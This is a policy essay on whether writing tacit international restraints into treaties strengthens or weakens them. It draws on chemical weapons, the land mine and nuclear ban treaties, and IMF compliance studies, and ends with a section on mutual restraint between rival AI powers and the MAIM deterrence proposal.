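Rivals have put several unwritten restraints into treaties, but a treaty may hold no better than the restraint it replaced. In *Codifying Custom* (2012), the legal scholar Timothy Meyer asks why states codify customary law. One explanation, which he calls the Clarification Thesis, is that states want to settle what a rule requires so that they can cooperate more easily. Another, the Compliance Thesis, is that they want monitoring, enforcement and ways of resolving disputes. He thinks that states often have a more selfish motive, which he calls capture, and codify a rule to define it in their own favour. According to a reply, *Custom, Codification, and the Verdict of History*, he considers the Clarification Thesis overstated but does not dismiss it.

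Other scholars argue that a treaty makes a breach more damaging to a government's reputation, or that it gives a norm supporters and procedures inside each country.

### How a text could help

A norm can fail because states do not know, or do not agree on, what it forbids. If so, a text that specifies this should prevent accidental breaches and let a victim respond without looking like the aggressor. Breaking a custom is also easier to justify than breaking a treaty. In *How Different Are Treaties and Modern Customary International Law?*, Meyer quotes Anthony D'Amato's view that customary law can change only if departures from it gain legal effect. A government that breaks a custom can therefore present its act as the start of a new rule.

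The Clarification Thesis assumes that confusion causes much of the trouble, but states that want different rules tend to agree only on words that each can read in its own way, as the superpowers did in the Basic Principles Agreement. Clear wording also lets a government see exactly what it can do without breaking the rule.

As Lipson argued, a treaty also puts more of a government's reputation at risk. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, point out that a treaty ties a particular promise to the general principle that states must keep their treaties. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, describes how this works for one rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The rule lets everyone judge by a single standard, regular consultations reveal policy, and investors, lawyers and other governments can press for compliance.

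This argument holds only if some audience learns of a breach, disapproves of it and matters to the violator. Simmons notes that governments that regularly ignore property rights have little reputation to lose. Breaking an unwritten norm can also hurt the violator, since its rival may abandon restraint that the violator values. A treaty strengthens the norm only to the extent that it adds to that harm.

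Inspections and dispute procedures are central to the Compliance Thesis. A government gains less from cheating if it expects inspectors to catch it, and a government that suspects a rival of cheating can check before it reacts. Abram and Antonia Chayes, leading defenders of this view, argued that a high chance of discovery deters deliberate violations whether or not sanctions follow. Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection – What?" had already questioned whether detection is enough without a response.

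The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, supports Iklé's doubt. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, report that one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent and that two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Robert Kaufman, whom they cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew of or suspected. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, so the case is better evidence of weak responses than of how well monitoring works.

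Finally, after ratification, parliaments pass laws, armies rewrite their manuals, and firms that have adapted to the rule may lobby to keep it. Finnemore and Sikkink describe campaigners in a domestic minority who cite international norms to strengthen their position. They can succeed only if somebody can check the government. In Simmons's data on the IMF rule, moving from 2.3 to 5.7 on a six-point scale of respect for the rule of law cut the chance of a violation by 45 percentage points, while democracy in itself made almost no difference. This suggests that domestic law strongly reinforces a norm mainly in states that already obey their own laws.

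### Chemical weapons from 1899 to 1993

States have written down the ban on chemical weapons three times. In 1899, before armies had used gas shells in war, governments at The Hague promised not to fire projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars where every belligerent had accepted it, and the United States refused to join.

The Hague declaration's precise wording made it easy to evade. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the Allied lines. Germany's defenders argued that the declaration did not apply because a cylinder is not a projectile. Another Hague rule forbade poison altogether, and the Allies denounced the attack, but within months they were using gas too. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 people during the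 war.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed this gap by banning the use in war of all poisonous gases and similar substances, regardless of how they were delivered. But it provided for no inspections, and states could still make and store gas. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many other states reserved the right to use gas against states outside the Protocol or in reply to a gas attack, so for them the Protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first against other parties.

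That promise held on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War but failed in two wars where both sides had joined the Protocol. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. UN experts found evidence of gas attacks in Iran in 1984, and the Security Council blamed Iraq by name in 1986 but imposed no sanctions. In both wars the attacker had little reason to fear gas in return, and a clear rule was evidently not enough to restrain it.

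The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997, added much of what the Protocol lacked. Its parties may not make, hold or transfer chemical weapons, or use them even in retaliation. The Convention defines these weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds an amount consistent with that use. Parties must declare and destroy their stocks under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and make violations a crime under their own law.

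The Chemical Weapons Convention also gave industry a reason to support it, by restricting trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. The American chemical industry stood to lose exports, so it pressed the Senate to approve the treaty. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty was not the only reason, because Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stock in the 1980s. But an unwritten norm against using gas would not have obliged states to give up the weapons or allowed outsiders to verify that they had.

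### Syria after 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. Syria had joined the 1925 Protocol but not the 1993 Convention. The Protocol bans gas "in war", which many lawyers read as war between states, and Syria was in a civil war. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened to bomb it. Within six weeks, the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to disarm Syria, Syria had applied to join the Convention, and the Security Council had endorsed the plan.

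Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under the threat of force, but the Chemical Weapons Convention helped American and Russian negotiators reach a deal quickly. The treaty already defined chemical weapons and provided a system of declarations and an inspectorate. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

The attacks continued, and from 2014 Syrian government helicopters dropped chlorine, which any country may own for purposes such as treating water. Syria did not have to declare its ordinary chlorine, but using it to kill people was plainly a breach because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines weapons by purpose. In April 2017, an air attack with sarin killed more than eighty people in Khan Shaykhun.

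In 2015 the Security Council set up a team to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017, and in June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to give the job to the OPCW. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for more attacks, including one at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. The Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

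The treaty organisation gave governments a way around the veto, which an unwritten norm could not have done, but they still lacked a penalty that the Syrian government feared enough to stop using chemical weapons. The Convention may still have limited the killing. No later chemical attack in Syria killed as many people as the one in August 2013, perhaps because most of the sarin was gone.

### Ratification and reciprocity in war

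In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow examined how states treated each of their enemies in twentieth-century wars between states, covering nine matters that included prisoners of war and civilians. He found that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but that ratification had no effect on the conduct of other governments. When both enemies had ratified, reciprocity was stronger, meaning that each side's conduct depended more on the other's.

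*Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, a chapter of Morrow's 2014 book *Order within anarchy*, argues that ratification leads both sides to expect that they will follow the rules if war breaks out. The threat of retaliation in kind backs this expectation when self-control fails. The book also reports that violations come early in a war, and that compliance varies with how easily individuals can break the rule. One soldier can shoot a prisoner, but a gas attack needs stocks, training and orders. States in the data were more likely to retaliate in kind against violations by individuals than against violations that were state policy, which is less encouraging for rules about weapons.

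In a review of the book, the legal scholar Chilton explains that ratification clarifies what each side expects and reveals which restrictions a country is likely to accept. If a democracy's signature mainly reveals what it already intended, its later good conduct does not prove that the treaty changed anything. It is harder to explain in this way why reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified, though such pairs may be alike in other respects. Chilton's survey experiment, *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, tested whether the public presses democracies to comply. It gave only qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do the same.

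### States that sign what they would do anyway

States generally comply with the treaties they sign, and by the early 1990s one group of scholars had concluded that states seldom need the threat of punishment to do so. Downs and colleagues call this group the managerial school because it treats violations as problems to manage and attributes them to vague wording, weak administration or sudden social change.

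States will rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so a low number of violations may reflect which treaties they choose to make. A comparable case is a school board member who has cut the budget for music. She hears few wrong notes at concerts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

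Downs and colleagues identify the easy pieces as shallow treaties, such as the 1972 interim US–Soviet agreement, which froze the number of land-based missile launchers. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent.

Their model shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries each charge a tariff of 100 percent and agree to reduce it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even threatening never to cooperate again cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

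Some deep treaties have worked without enforcement, such as the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. Downs and colleagues doubt that this treaty was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet system that would have kept building the missiles soon collapsed. Their argument is fair in this case, but a critic could use it to dismiss almost any deep agreement that followed a change of government.

### Constraint or screening

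Simmons tried to measure what a treaty adds by studying Article VIII of the IMF agreement. Governments that accept this article promise to let people obtain foreign currency to pay ordinary bills abroad, such as those for imports. Members choose whether to accept it but cannot withdraw later.

Simmons examined 133 countries over an average of about twenty years, controlling for economic conditions. A typical country without the commitment had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments, and an otherwise identical country with it had a 69 percent chance. The gap was widest two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, at about 27 percentage points, and had practically disappeared after six years.

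Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that the countries that signed were already different from those that didn't. About four years before they signed, the share of them with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF usually urged members to sign only once they had removed most restrictions. Differences between signatories and other countries may therefore reflect which countries chose to sign, not the effect of signing.

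To deal with this, she modelled the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments. In simplified form, a state signs if

*a + bw + u > 0*

and a signatory restricts payments if

*c + dx + e > 0*

Here *w* and *x* are conditions that researchers can measure, such as economic growth, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are numbers estimated from the data. Everything unmeasured goes into *u* and *e*. A government that believes in open markets will have a high *u*, which makes it likely to sign, and a low *e*, which makes it unlikely to restrict payments. In an ordinary comparison, the effect of that belief would look like an effect of the treaty.

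Von Stein estimated the correlation between *u* and *e* at −0.53 for signatories, and fitted a separate equation for countries that had not signed. After this adjustment, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because qualifying takes enough effort to keep out governments that do not intend to comply.

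Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. Only governments that expect to comply will sign, but they may later face a temptation they did not foresee, and resist it because they signed. Countries may also remove restrictions early because they are about to commit, which would count as an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this last point, noting that signatories behaved worse in later years than in the year they signed, and that they already differed from other countries long before signing.

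Her results were sensitive to modelling choices. When Simmons and Hopkins reran her model on the assumption that no hidden factor linked signing and compliance, the estimate for the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the two original studies must therefore have come from other choices, such as how each adjusted for the time since the last restriction.

They then matched between 42 and 47 countries that signed with countries that did not, choosing pairs with similar economies and the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. Signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year and by 24.2 points the year after. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences between the countries. Still, even von Stein found some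 effect in the first year, so the commitment probably held some governments back for a short time.

### Norms that states already observe

A treaty that codifies a tacit norm requires little change in behavior when states sign it, so later compliance alone cannot show that the treaty helped. The test is how states would have behaved without it once they were seriously tempted to break the norm. A ban on gas does not disadvantage an army in peacetime, but it could greatly disadvantage one that is losing a war.

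The largest estimates for Article VIII are weak evidence about norms that states already observe. The countries that Simmons and Hopkins matched were still restricting payments about two-thirds of the time shortly before signing, so the 24-point effect applies to governments that were changing course. Countries that had gone five years without restrictions are a closer parallel. Simmons put their chance of imposing restrictions again at 5.8 percent without the commitment and 3.5 percent with it. That would cut the risk by about two-fifths, which would matter if a breach could start a war. But when Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model, they could not distinguish an effect at five years from zero.

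Investors can punish a country that breaks Article VIII by taking their business elsewhere, but military rivals mostly have to rely on retaliation, so Morrow's results are a better guide for them. Those results suggest that a treaty helps most if both rivals ratify it and each can answer a breach in kind, and that a democracy should not rely much on a non-democratic rival's signature alone.

There is stronger evidence that a treaty can add provisions to a norm against use, such as a duty to disarm and a right to inspect. These provisions can matter even to states that did not join the treaty at the start. The Chemical Weapons Convention was already twenty years old when the United States and Russia used it to disarm Syria.

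## Arguments that codification freezes, narrows or splits a norm

Critics of codification argue that writing a norm down can damage it. New technology may overtake the text, or the text may omit conduct that the older restraint covered. Powerful states may draft it to suit themselves, and governments may label their actions so that the rules don't apply. Negotiations may also fail and leave a public record of disagreement.

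### Texts that fall behind technology

A norm ossifies when it is fixed in a text that states can no longer adapt to new conditions. *The Many Paths of Change in International Law* (Krisch and Yildiz 2023) describes treaties as too slow and difficult to negotiate and amend to keep up with change. States have no common legislature that can pass a new law when a new weapon appears, so the parties to a treaty have to bargain again, and some of them may prefer the old wording.

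New technology led to a dispute over what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned. The treaty defined a missile defence as a system "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and it banned testing such systems in space. In the 1980s President Reagan wanted to develop lasers that could shoot down missiles from orbit. His officials claimed in 1985 that the ban on testing did not cover technologies invented after 1972. Leading senators objected that the Senate had approved the treaty on a stricter reading, and the Clinton administration returned to that reading in 1993. In 1997 the United States and Russia signed agreements that separated banned defences from permitted ones, but these never took effect. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty.

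The failed agreements of 1997 support the critics, since both governments wanted to update the text but could not complete the process. However, Bush wanted a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned under any interpretation, so better wording would not have kept him in it.

Krisch and Yildiz also argue that reinterpretation and shifts in custom change international law more often than new treaties do. Kleinlein (2018), in *Matters of Interpretation*, gives the example of the word "peace" in the UN Charter. The Charter lets the Security Council respond to threats to peace, which its drafters understood mainly as threats of war between states. Since the end of the Cold War, the Council has treated civil wars and humanitarian disasters as threats to peace too.

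The International Law Commission has changed its methods too. According to Azaria (2020), in *'Codification by Interpretation'*, the Commission used to draft texts for states to adopt as treaties, such as the 1969 convention on the law of treaties. It has recently published non-binding interpretations of that convention instead, which fill gaps without amending it. Azaria calls these an "offer of interpretation" that states can accept or reject. The interpretations carry some weight, since the International Court of Justice had expressly relied on the Commission's work in 23 decisions by January 2020.

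Reinterpretation weakens the critics' case more for treaties with many members than for a treaty between two rivals, who usually have no court or commission that both accept. It is also hard to see from outside, so a government may learn too late that its rival has adopted a new reading. Still, unwritten law is not clearly more flexible. On the usual legal view, a customary rule changes only when nearly all states change their practice. Two governments can adjust a tacit understanding more easily, but neither can be sure that the other has made the same adjustment.

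### What the text leaves out

Readers may infer from a list of forbidden acts that everything else is allowed. International law partly supports this inference. In 1927, in a case about a collision involving the French ship *Lotus*, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that one cannot presume restrictions on a state's independence.

The 1963 test ban treaty was narrower than the restraint that preceded it. The 1958 moratorium had covered every kind of nuclear test, but the treaty exempted tests underground. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out about 1,200 underground tests, roughly twice as many as all the tests they had conducted before the treaty.

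The moratorium had already collapsed before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause this narrowing. A partial ban was better than unrestricted testing, but it may have delayed a complete ban by ending most of the fallout that had turned the public against testing. States did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

The land mine treaty also does not ban anti-tank mines, which a person's weight is not supposed to set off, as The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* explains. The day before Poland left the treaty in February 2026, its prime minister, Donald Tusk, attended a demonstration of an unmanned vehicle that lays anti-tank mines. Poland could have used the vehicle without leaving the treaty. But armies used anti-tank mines freely before 1997, so the treaty did not weaken any existing restraint on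 them.

Negotiators can also guard against the inference that a treaty permits whatever it does not ban. The preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare states that the principles of humanity and the public conscience still protect people in cases its rules do not cover. Lawyers call this the Martens clause, after the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens, and dispute how much it requires. At the least, it stops a government from citing an omission as permission. Two rivals could similarly state in an agreement that their other understandings remain in place.

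### Rules that suit their authors

Under the Capture Thesis in Meyer's *Codifying Custom*, states often write rules to suit themselves, even if this leaves states as a whole worse off. Treaties suit this purpose better than custom, which develops through scattered claims and counterclaims that no government controls. Meyer pointed out in a later essay that states in treaty talks can exclude others, control the agenda and trade concessions on one issue for gains on another.

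Meyer applies the thesis to the outlawing of the slave trade. Britain banned its own trade in 1807, but its sugar colonies still had to compete with planters who could import slaves. British warships could not lawfully search foreign ships in peacetime, and the general law of nations still allowed the trade, as American critics of Britain's plans insisted (Martinez 2011). Britain therefore signed treaties with one country after another, and in 1817 it paid Spain £400,000 to agree. The treaties let British warships seize foreign slave ships and bring them before joint courts.

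Martinez (2008) reports in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* that the antislavery courts heard more than 600 cases between 1817 and 1871 and freed almost 80,000 people. In their busiest years, they may have dealt with one in every five or six ships in the transatlantic slave trade.

The slave trade treaties served British planters and the British navy, which fits Meyer's thesis that powerful states write rules that suit them. The treaties don't support the claim that everyone else loses, because they hardly harmed the general welfare if that includes the welfare of the enslaved people on the ships.

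Bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors, fit the thesis better. Custom already required a government that seized foreign property to pay compensation, but states disagreed about how much. In 1974 the UN General Assembly, where poor countries had a majority, adopted a text that left the amount largely to the law of the country that seized the property. Rich countries then pursued the terms they wanted in separate treaties with poor countries that were competing for investment. Governments have signed more than two thousand such treaties, but talks among the wealthy economies on a general agreement collapsed in 1998.

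Critics say the weaker party to a bilateral investment treaty can only accept or refuse the terms, so these treaties are not evidence of a rule that binds everyone. *A BIT on Custom* (Alvarez, 2010) defends them as a source of general law. Poor countries had rejected similar terms when they acted together, which is strong evidence that bargaining one at a time favoured rich countries, even if Alvarez is right about the treaties' legal effect.

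*Custom, Codification, and the Verdict of History*, a reply to Meyer, accepts that states may codify for selfish reasons but argues that his model overstates how often they can succeed. It adds that international law already limits such capture because it codifies rules through procedures that partly bypass the need for each state's consent.

Leaving a rule unwritten does not protect weak states either. Helfer and Wuerth, in *Customary International Law*, identify a category of custom that powerful states impose on weaker ones. They also describe how a state can stay out of a treaty and still claim that the parts it likes are binding as custom. The United States, for example, has never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but since 1983 it has treated the convention's navigation rules as customary law.

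Weaker states can use codification too. In 1952 Chile, Ecuador and Peru declared rights over the sea up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts. Meyer mentions the declaration as a way of fixing their position on custom. The major naval powers rejected such claims, but the 1982 convention gave every coastal state an economic zone of that width. This outcome is some evidence against Meyer's warning that rival regional texts entrench divisions, although this division lasted thirty years.

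### Avoiding the word that triggers the rules

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that the growth of the written laws of war has given states a reason not to declare war. A government that declares war concedes that those laws apply to it, and complying has become harder as the laws have multiplied. In her data on wars between states since 1815, declarations of war became rare after the mid-twentieth century. So did peace treaties, which used to end most such wars, and a government that signs one also concedes that there was a war. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 without a declaration of war or a peace treaty.

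The Geneva Conventions of 1949 complicate Fazal's explanation because they apply to any armed conflict between their parties, whether or not anyone has declared war. Since then, a government has gained little legal freedom by not declaring war. The UN Charter of 1945 offers another explanation. It bans most uses of force, so a government that declared war might appear to admit that it was breaking the Charter.

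The war that began between Japan and China in 1937 is an older case that supports the general idea. Neither country declared war, partly because American neutrality law would then have cut off their supplies of American arms. That law was a national statute rather than a treaty, but the incentive to avoid it was the same.

Officials have avoided the word "genocide" for similar reasons. The 1948 Genocide Convention obliges its parties to prevent genocide. In May 1994, during the mass killing of Tutsi in Rwanda, a US Defense Department paper warned that a finding of genocide could commit the government to act. For weeks, American spokespeople said only that "acts of genocide" might have occurred. Ten years later, Secretary of State Colin Powell called the killings in Darfur, in western Sudan, genocide, but added that the finding required no new action. By then, American lawyers had concluded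 that using the word committed their government to very little. This gave officials less reason to avoid it, but also made the duty to prevent genocide look weaker.

The Geneva Conventions address this problem by making the rule depend on facts that others can observe instead of a label that the government chooses. This works only if those facts are fairly plain. Otherwise, a government can still argue that its conduct falls just outside the definition, as the dispute over "enhanced interrogation" showed.

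### Disagreement that nobody had needed to settle

States can observe the same restraint for different reasons as long as nobody asks them to agree on a text. If they try to agree on one and fail, each learns that the others never shared its view. This happened at the UN after its experts agreed on eleven voluntary cyber norms in 2015. A new group tried to spell out how the law of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations, but the talks broke down in June 2017, and Cuba's expert publicly rejected the proposed wording.

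Governments that had assumed there was agreement now had a record of dissent. The damage was limited because another expert group recognised in 2021 that the laws of war apply to cyber operations during armed conflict. No state had to renounce the eleven norms in the meantime.

Even a successful treaty can make it harder to prove that a rule binds states outside it. The American lawyer Richard Baxter described this problem, now known as Baxter's paradox, in lectures in 1970. Suppose 190 states refrain from an act and 170 of them join a treaty against it. Before the treaty, the restraint of all 190 could count as evidence of a custom. Afterwards, a sceptic can say that the 170 members are only keeping their treaty promise. That leaves the conduct of the 20 outsiders as evidence, which shrinks as more states join.

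Judges have found ways around the paradox. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found a customary ban on the use of force, although almost every state was already bound by the UN Charter. The court relied heavily on General Assembly resolutions as evidence of what states believed the law to be. Parties to a treaty can also provide such evidence by declaring that they would regard its rule as binding even without the treaty.

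### The nuclear ban treaty

In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies did not take part. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than seventy parties. Its preamble describes "any use" of nuclear weapons as contrary to the laws of war. As Chatham House points out, this goes further than the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, which left open whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence.

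NATO governments responded in 2017 with a joint statement that they would not accept any argument that the treaty "reflects or in any way contributes to" customary law, and they repeated it in 2020. Chatham House considers such detailed legal language unusual for NATO and thinks the statements serve two purposes. First, they help prevent a custom from forming, because a custom can hardly form without the states that a rule specially affects, and nuclear-armed states and their allies have a strong claim to be among them. Second, if a custom did form, the statements would help NATO members show that they had persistently objected and were therefore exempt. Chatham House suggests that NATO reaffirm its position from time to time.

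The disagreement was already open before the treaty, because the nuclear powers had been voting against similar General Assembly resolutions for decades. But the treaty led NATO members without nuclear weapons to join a collective legal objection, which makes a customary ban less likely to develop from long practice.

Baxter's paradox hardly applies to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so nobody can explain those states' restraint since 1945 as obedience to the treaty. Their refusal to accept a legal duty was already preventing a customary rule from forming before the treaty was adopted.

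There is also little sign that the treaty harmed the tacit norm against using nuclear weapons, since governments that rejected a legal ban still endorsed restraint. In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That November, the leaders of the G20 countries called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". These are only political statements, however, and Russia made nuclear threats over Ukraine that year.

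### Leaving the land mine treaty

Until 2025 the land mine treaty looked like a success even without the great powers. Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the treaty created a strong social standard that changed the conduct of its members and of major military powers outside it, including the United States. American practice gives his argument some support. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, and in 2014 it promised not to use them outside Korea.

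However, American restraint began before the treaty, when Congress banned exports of the mines in 1992. It has also been unstable. President Donald Trump dropped the 2014 policy in 2020, President Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. Bower's case is stronger for the treaty's members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

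Five members have now left. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that all the withdrawals are complete.

| State | Notice given | Took effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Growing military threat from Russia and Belarus |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Worsening security |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Defence against Russia, which never joined the treaty |

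According to *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines* (Dzheripa, 2026), Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, signed a law on withdrawing from the treaty in July 2025, and his foreign ministry argued that the treaty limited Ukraine's right to defend itself. But the treaty does not let a state at war leave until the war is over. Global Rift reports that Ukraine now claims to have "suspended" the treaty, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say it cannot do.

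The five withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention partly support the argument that codification freezes a norm. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, promised that his country would stockpile mines but not use them in peacetime, according to Fakti.bg's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*. Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, told the Associated Press that Poland would lay mines only under a "realistic threat of Russian aggression". A less strict treaty might have kept these states in, but the convention bans stockpiling as well as use and permits no reservations, so a government that wanted only to hold mines in reserve had to leave it entirely.

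A looser text would also have achieved much less. The duty to destroy stocks made the promise hard to reverse. Poland finished destroying its mines in 2016 and now has to start manufacturing them again. Finland plans to acquire a million, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026). Stubb and Zalewski concede little with their promises, because the norm was always meant to apply in war.

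All five countries that withdrew border Russia, and more than 160 states remain members, so the withdrawals do not yet amount to a general collapse. They fit Simmons and Jo's point that a norm is vulnerable when one shock can affect many of its supporters at once. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, which suggests that the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals. But in its hardest test so far, the treaty lost most of the members that faced a dangerous neighbour outside it.

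An unwritten norm would probably not have held any better. Governments that fear invasion would have had the same reason to abandon it, and could have done so without giving six months' notice or a public explanation. The notice period gives other governments time to object or offer help, although it also lets an enemy know when the mines will return.

### When each side is right

Whether a text freezes a norm depends on how it defines the forbidden act and who can interpret it. The risk is greatest when technology is changing the act and the parties accept no common interpreter. A definition based on purpose, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, lasts longer than one based on current equipment. Regular review meetings can also help if the parties still want the norm.

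A partial treaty does harm when it replaces a broader restraint that was still working. If the broader restraint has already broken down, as the nuclear testing moratorium had by 1963, a partial treaty is an improvement. Governments should therefore compare a draft with what each side would do without a treaty, rather than with an ideal ban.

Capture is less of a danger between two rivals of similar strength, because each can refuse terms that favour the other. The states at risk are those left out of the negotiations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted, let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required every other member to forgo them.

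Failed talks are riskier when restraint depends on silence than when states already disagree openly. Soviet tolerance of American reconnaissance satellites, for example, depended partly on silence, and a public demand for a treaty might well have led to a refusal. Private soundings would have been safer. States already disagree openly over the legality of nuclear weapons, so a failed or partial treaty on that question reveals little new.

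The case for codification is strongest when states need to destroy weapons, admit inspectors or give warning before they change course, as well as show restraint. It is weaker when the states whose conduct matters will not join. The land mine treaty could bind Poland and Finland but not Russia, whose conduct both gave, directly or indirectly, as their reason for leaving.

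## Forbearance from AI sabotage and from superintelligence bids: two norms that pull against each other

Two rival AI powers might try to refrain both from sabotaging each other's AI projects and from making a superintelligence bid. Such a bid is a state's attempt to gain a decisive advantage by being first to build AI far beyond human ability. Each restraint looks worth having by itself, but a norm that removed the fear of sabotage could make a bid more attractive, because that fear is one reason a state might decide against one.

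### What each state would give up

A state forbears from sabotage if it could damage or disable a rival's AI project but chooses not to, expecting the rival to hold back too. The restraint covers its armed forces and intelligence services, and any company or hacker working on their orders. A breach is any act, secret or open, meant to stop the project or make it work worse. Espionage is not a breach, because a spy who copies a plan leaves the project running as before.

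Forbearance from superintelligence bids has to bind companies as well, since they build most of the leading AI systems. A state forbears if it neither starts a bid nor knowingly lets a company under its jurisdiction carry one through. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines superintelligence as a system "exceeding human capabilities across all strategically important domains". A bid aims at a lead that others cannot make up, so ordinary frontier development, in which companies release better models and competitors catch up, is not a bid, however much the companies spend.

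States cannot directly observe whether a rival is aiming for superintelligence, so they would need an outward sign. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which each generation of AI systems designs the next. They distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people. That boundary may be hard to draw. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI coding agents arguably already show the early stages of such self-reinforcing progress.

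These definitions leave some awkward cases:

| Act | Breach? | Why it is awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a rival's trained model | No, it is espionage | It can wipe out the rival's lead as surely as damage would |
| Keeping hidden access to a rival's computers | Not until someone uses it to do harm | The victim cannot tell what the access is for |
| Refusing to sell a rival advanced chips | No, a state may withhold its own goods | The purpose may be to slow the rival down |
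| A company automating its research to make money | Only if it seeks a decisive lead and its government knowingly allows this | From abroad it looks the same as a bid |
| Racing to superintelligence because a rival seems about to | Yes | The state will call its action defensive |

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed a way to deter bids for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

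One argument holds that fear of sabotage by rivals would deter a state from seeking sole control of a superintelligence. A state that had such control might invent weapons that overcame everyone else's, including nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, every country would be in danger. Other powers would therefore disable the project before either could happen. They could do this because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect. A government that foresaw this would expect its bid to fail and would not make one.

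Under MAIM, governments threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, since a government only has to expect that somebody will sabotage its project.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the proposal blurs a prediction with a recommendation. It contains both, since Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten sabotage anyway and want them to do it in a more orderly way. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, begin with mild measures, accept inspections and avoid fortifying their own projects so heavily that rivals panicked.

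### Detection, thresholds and escalation

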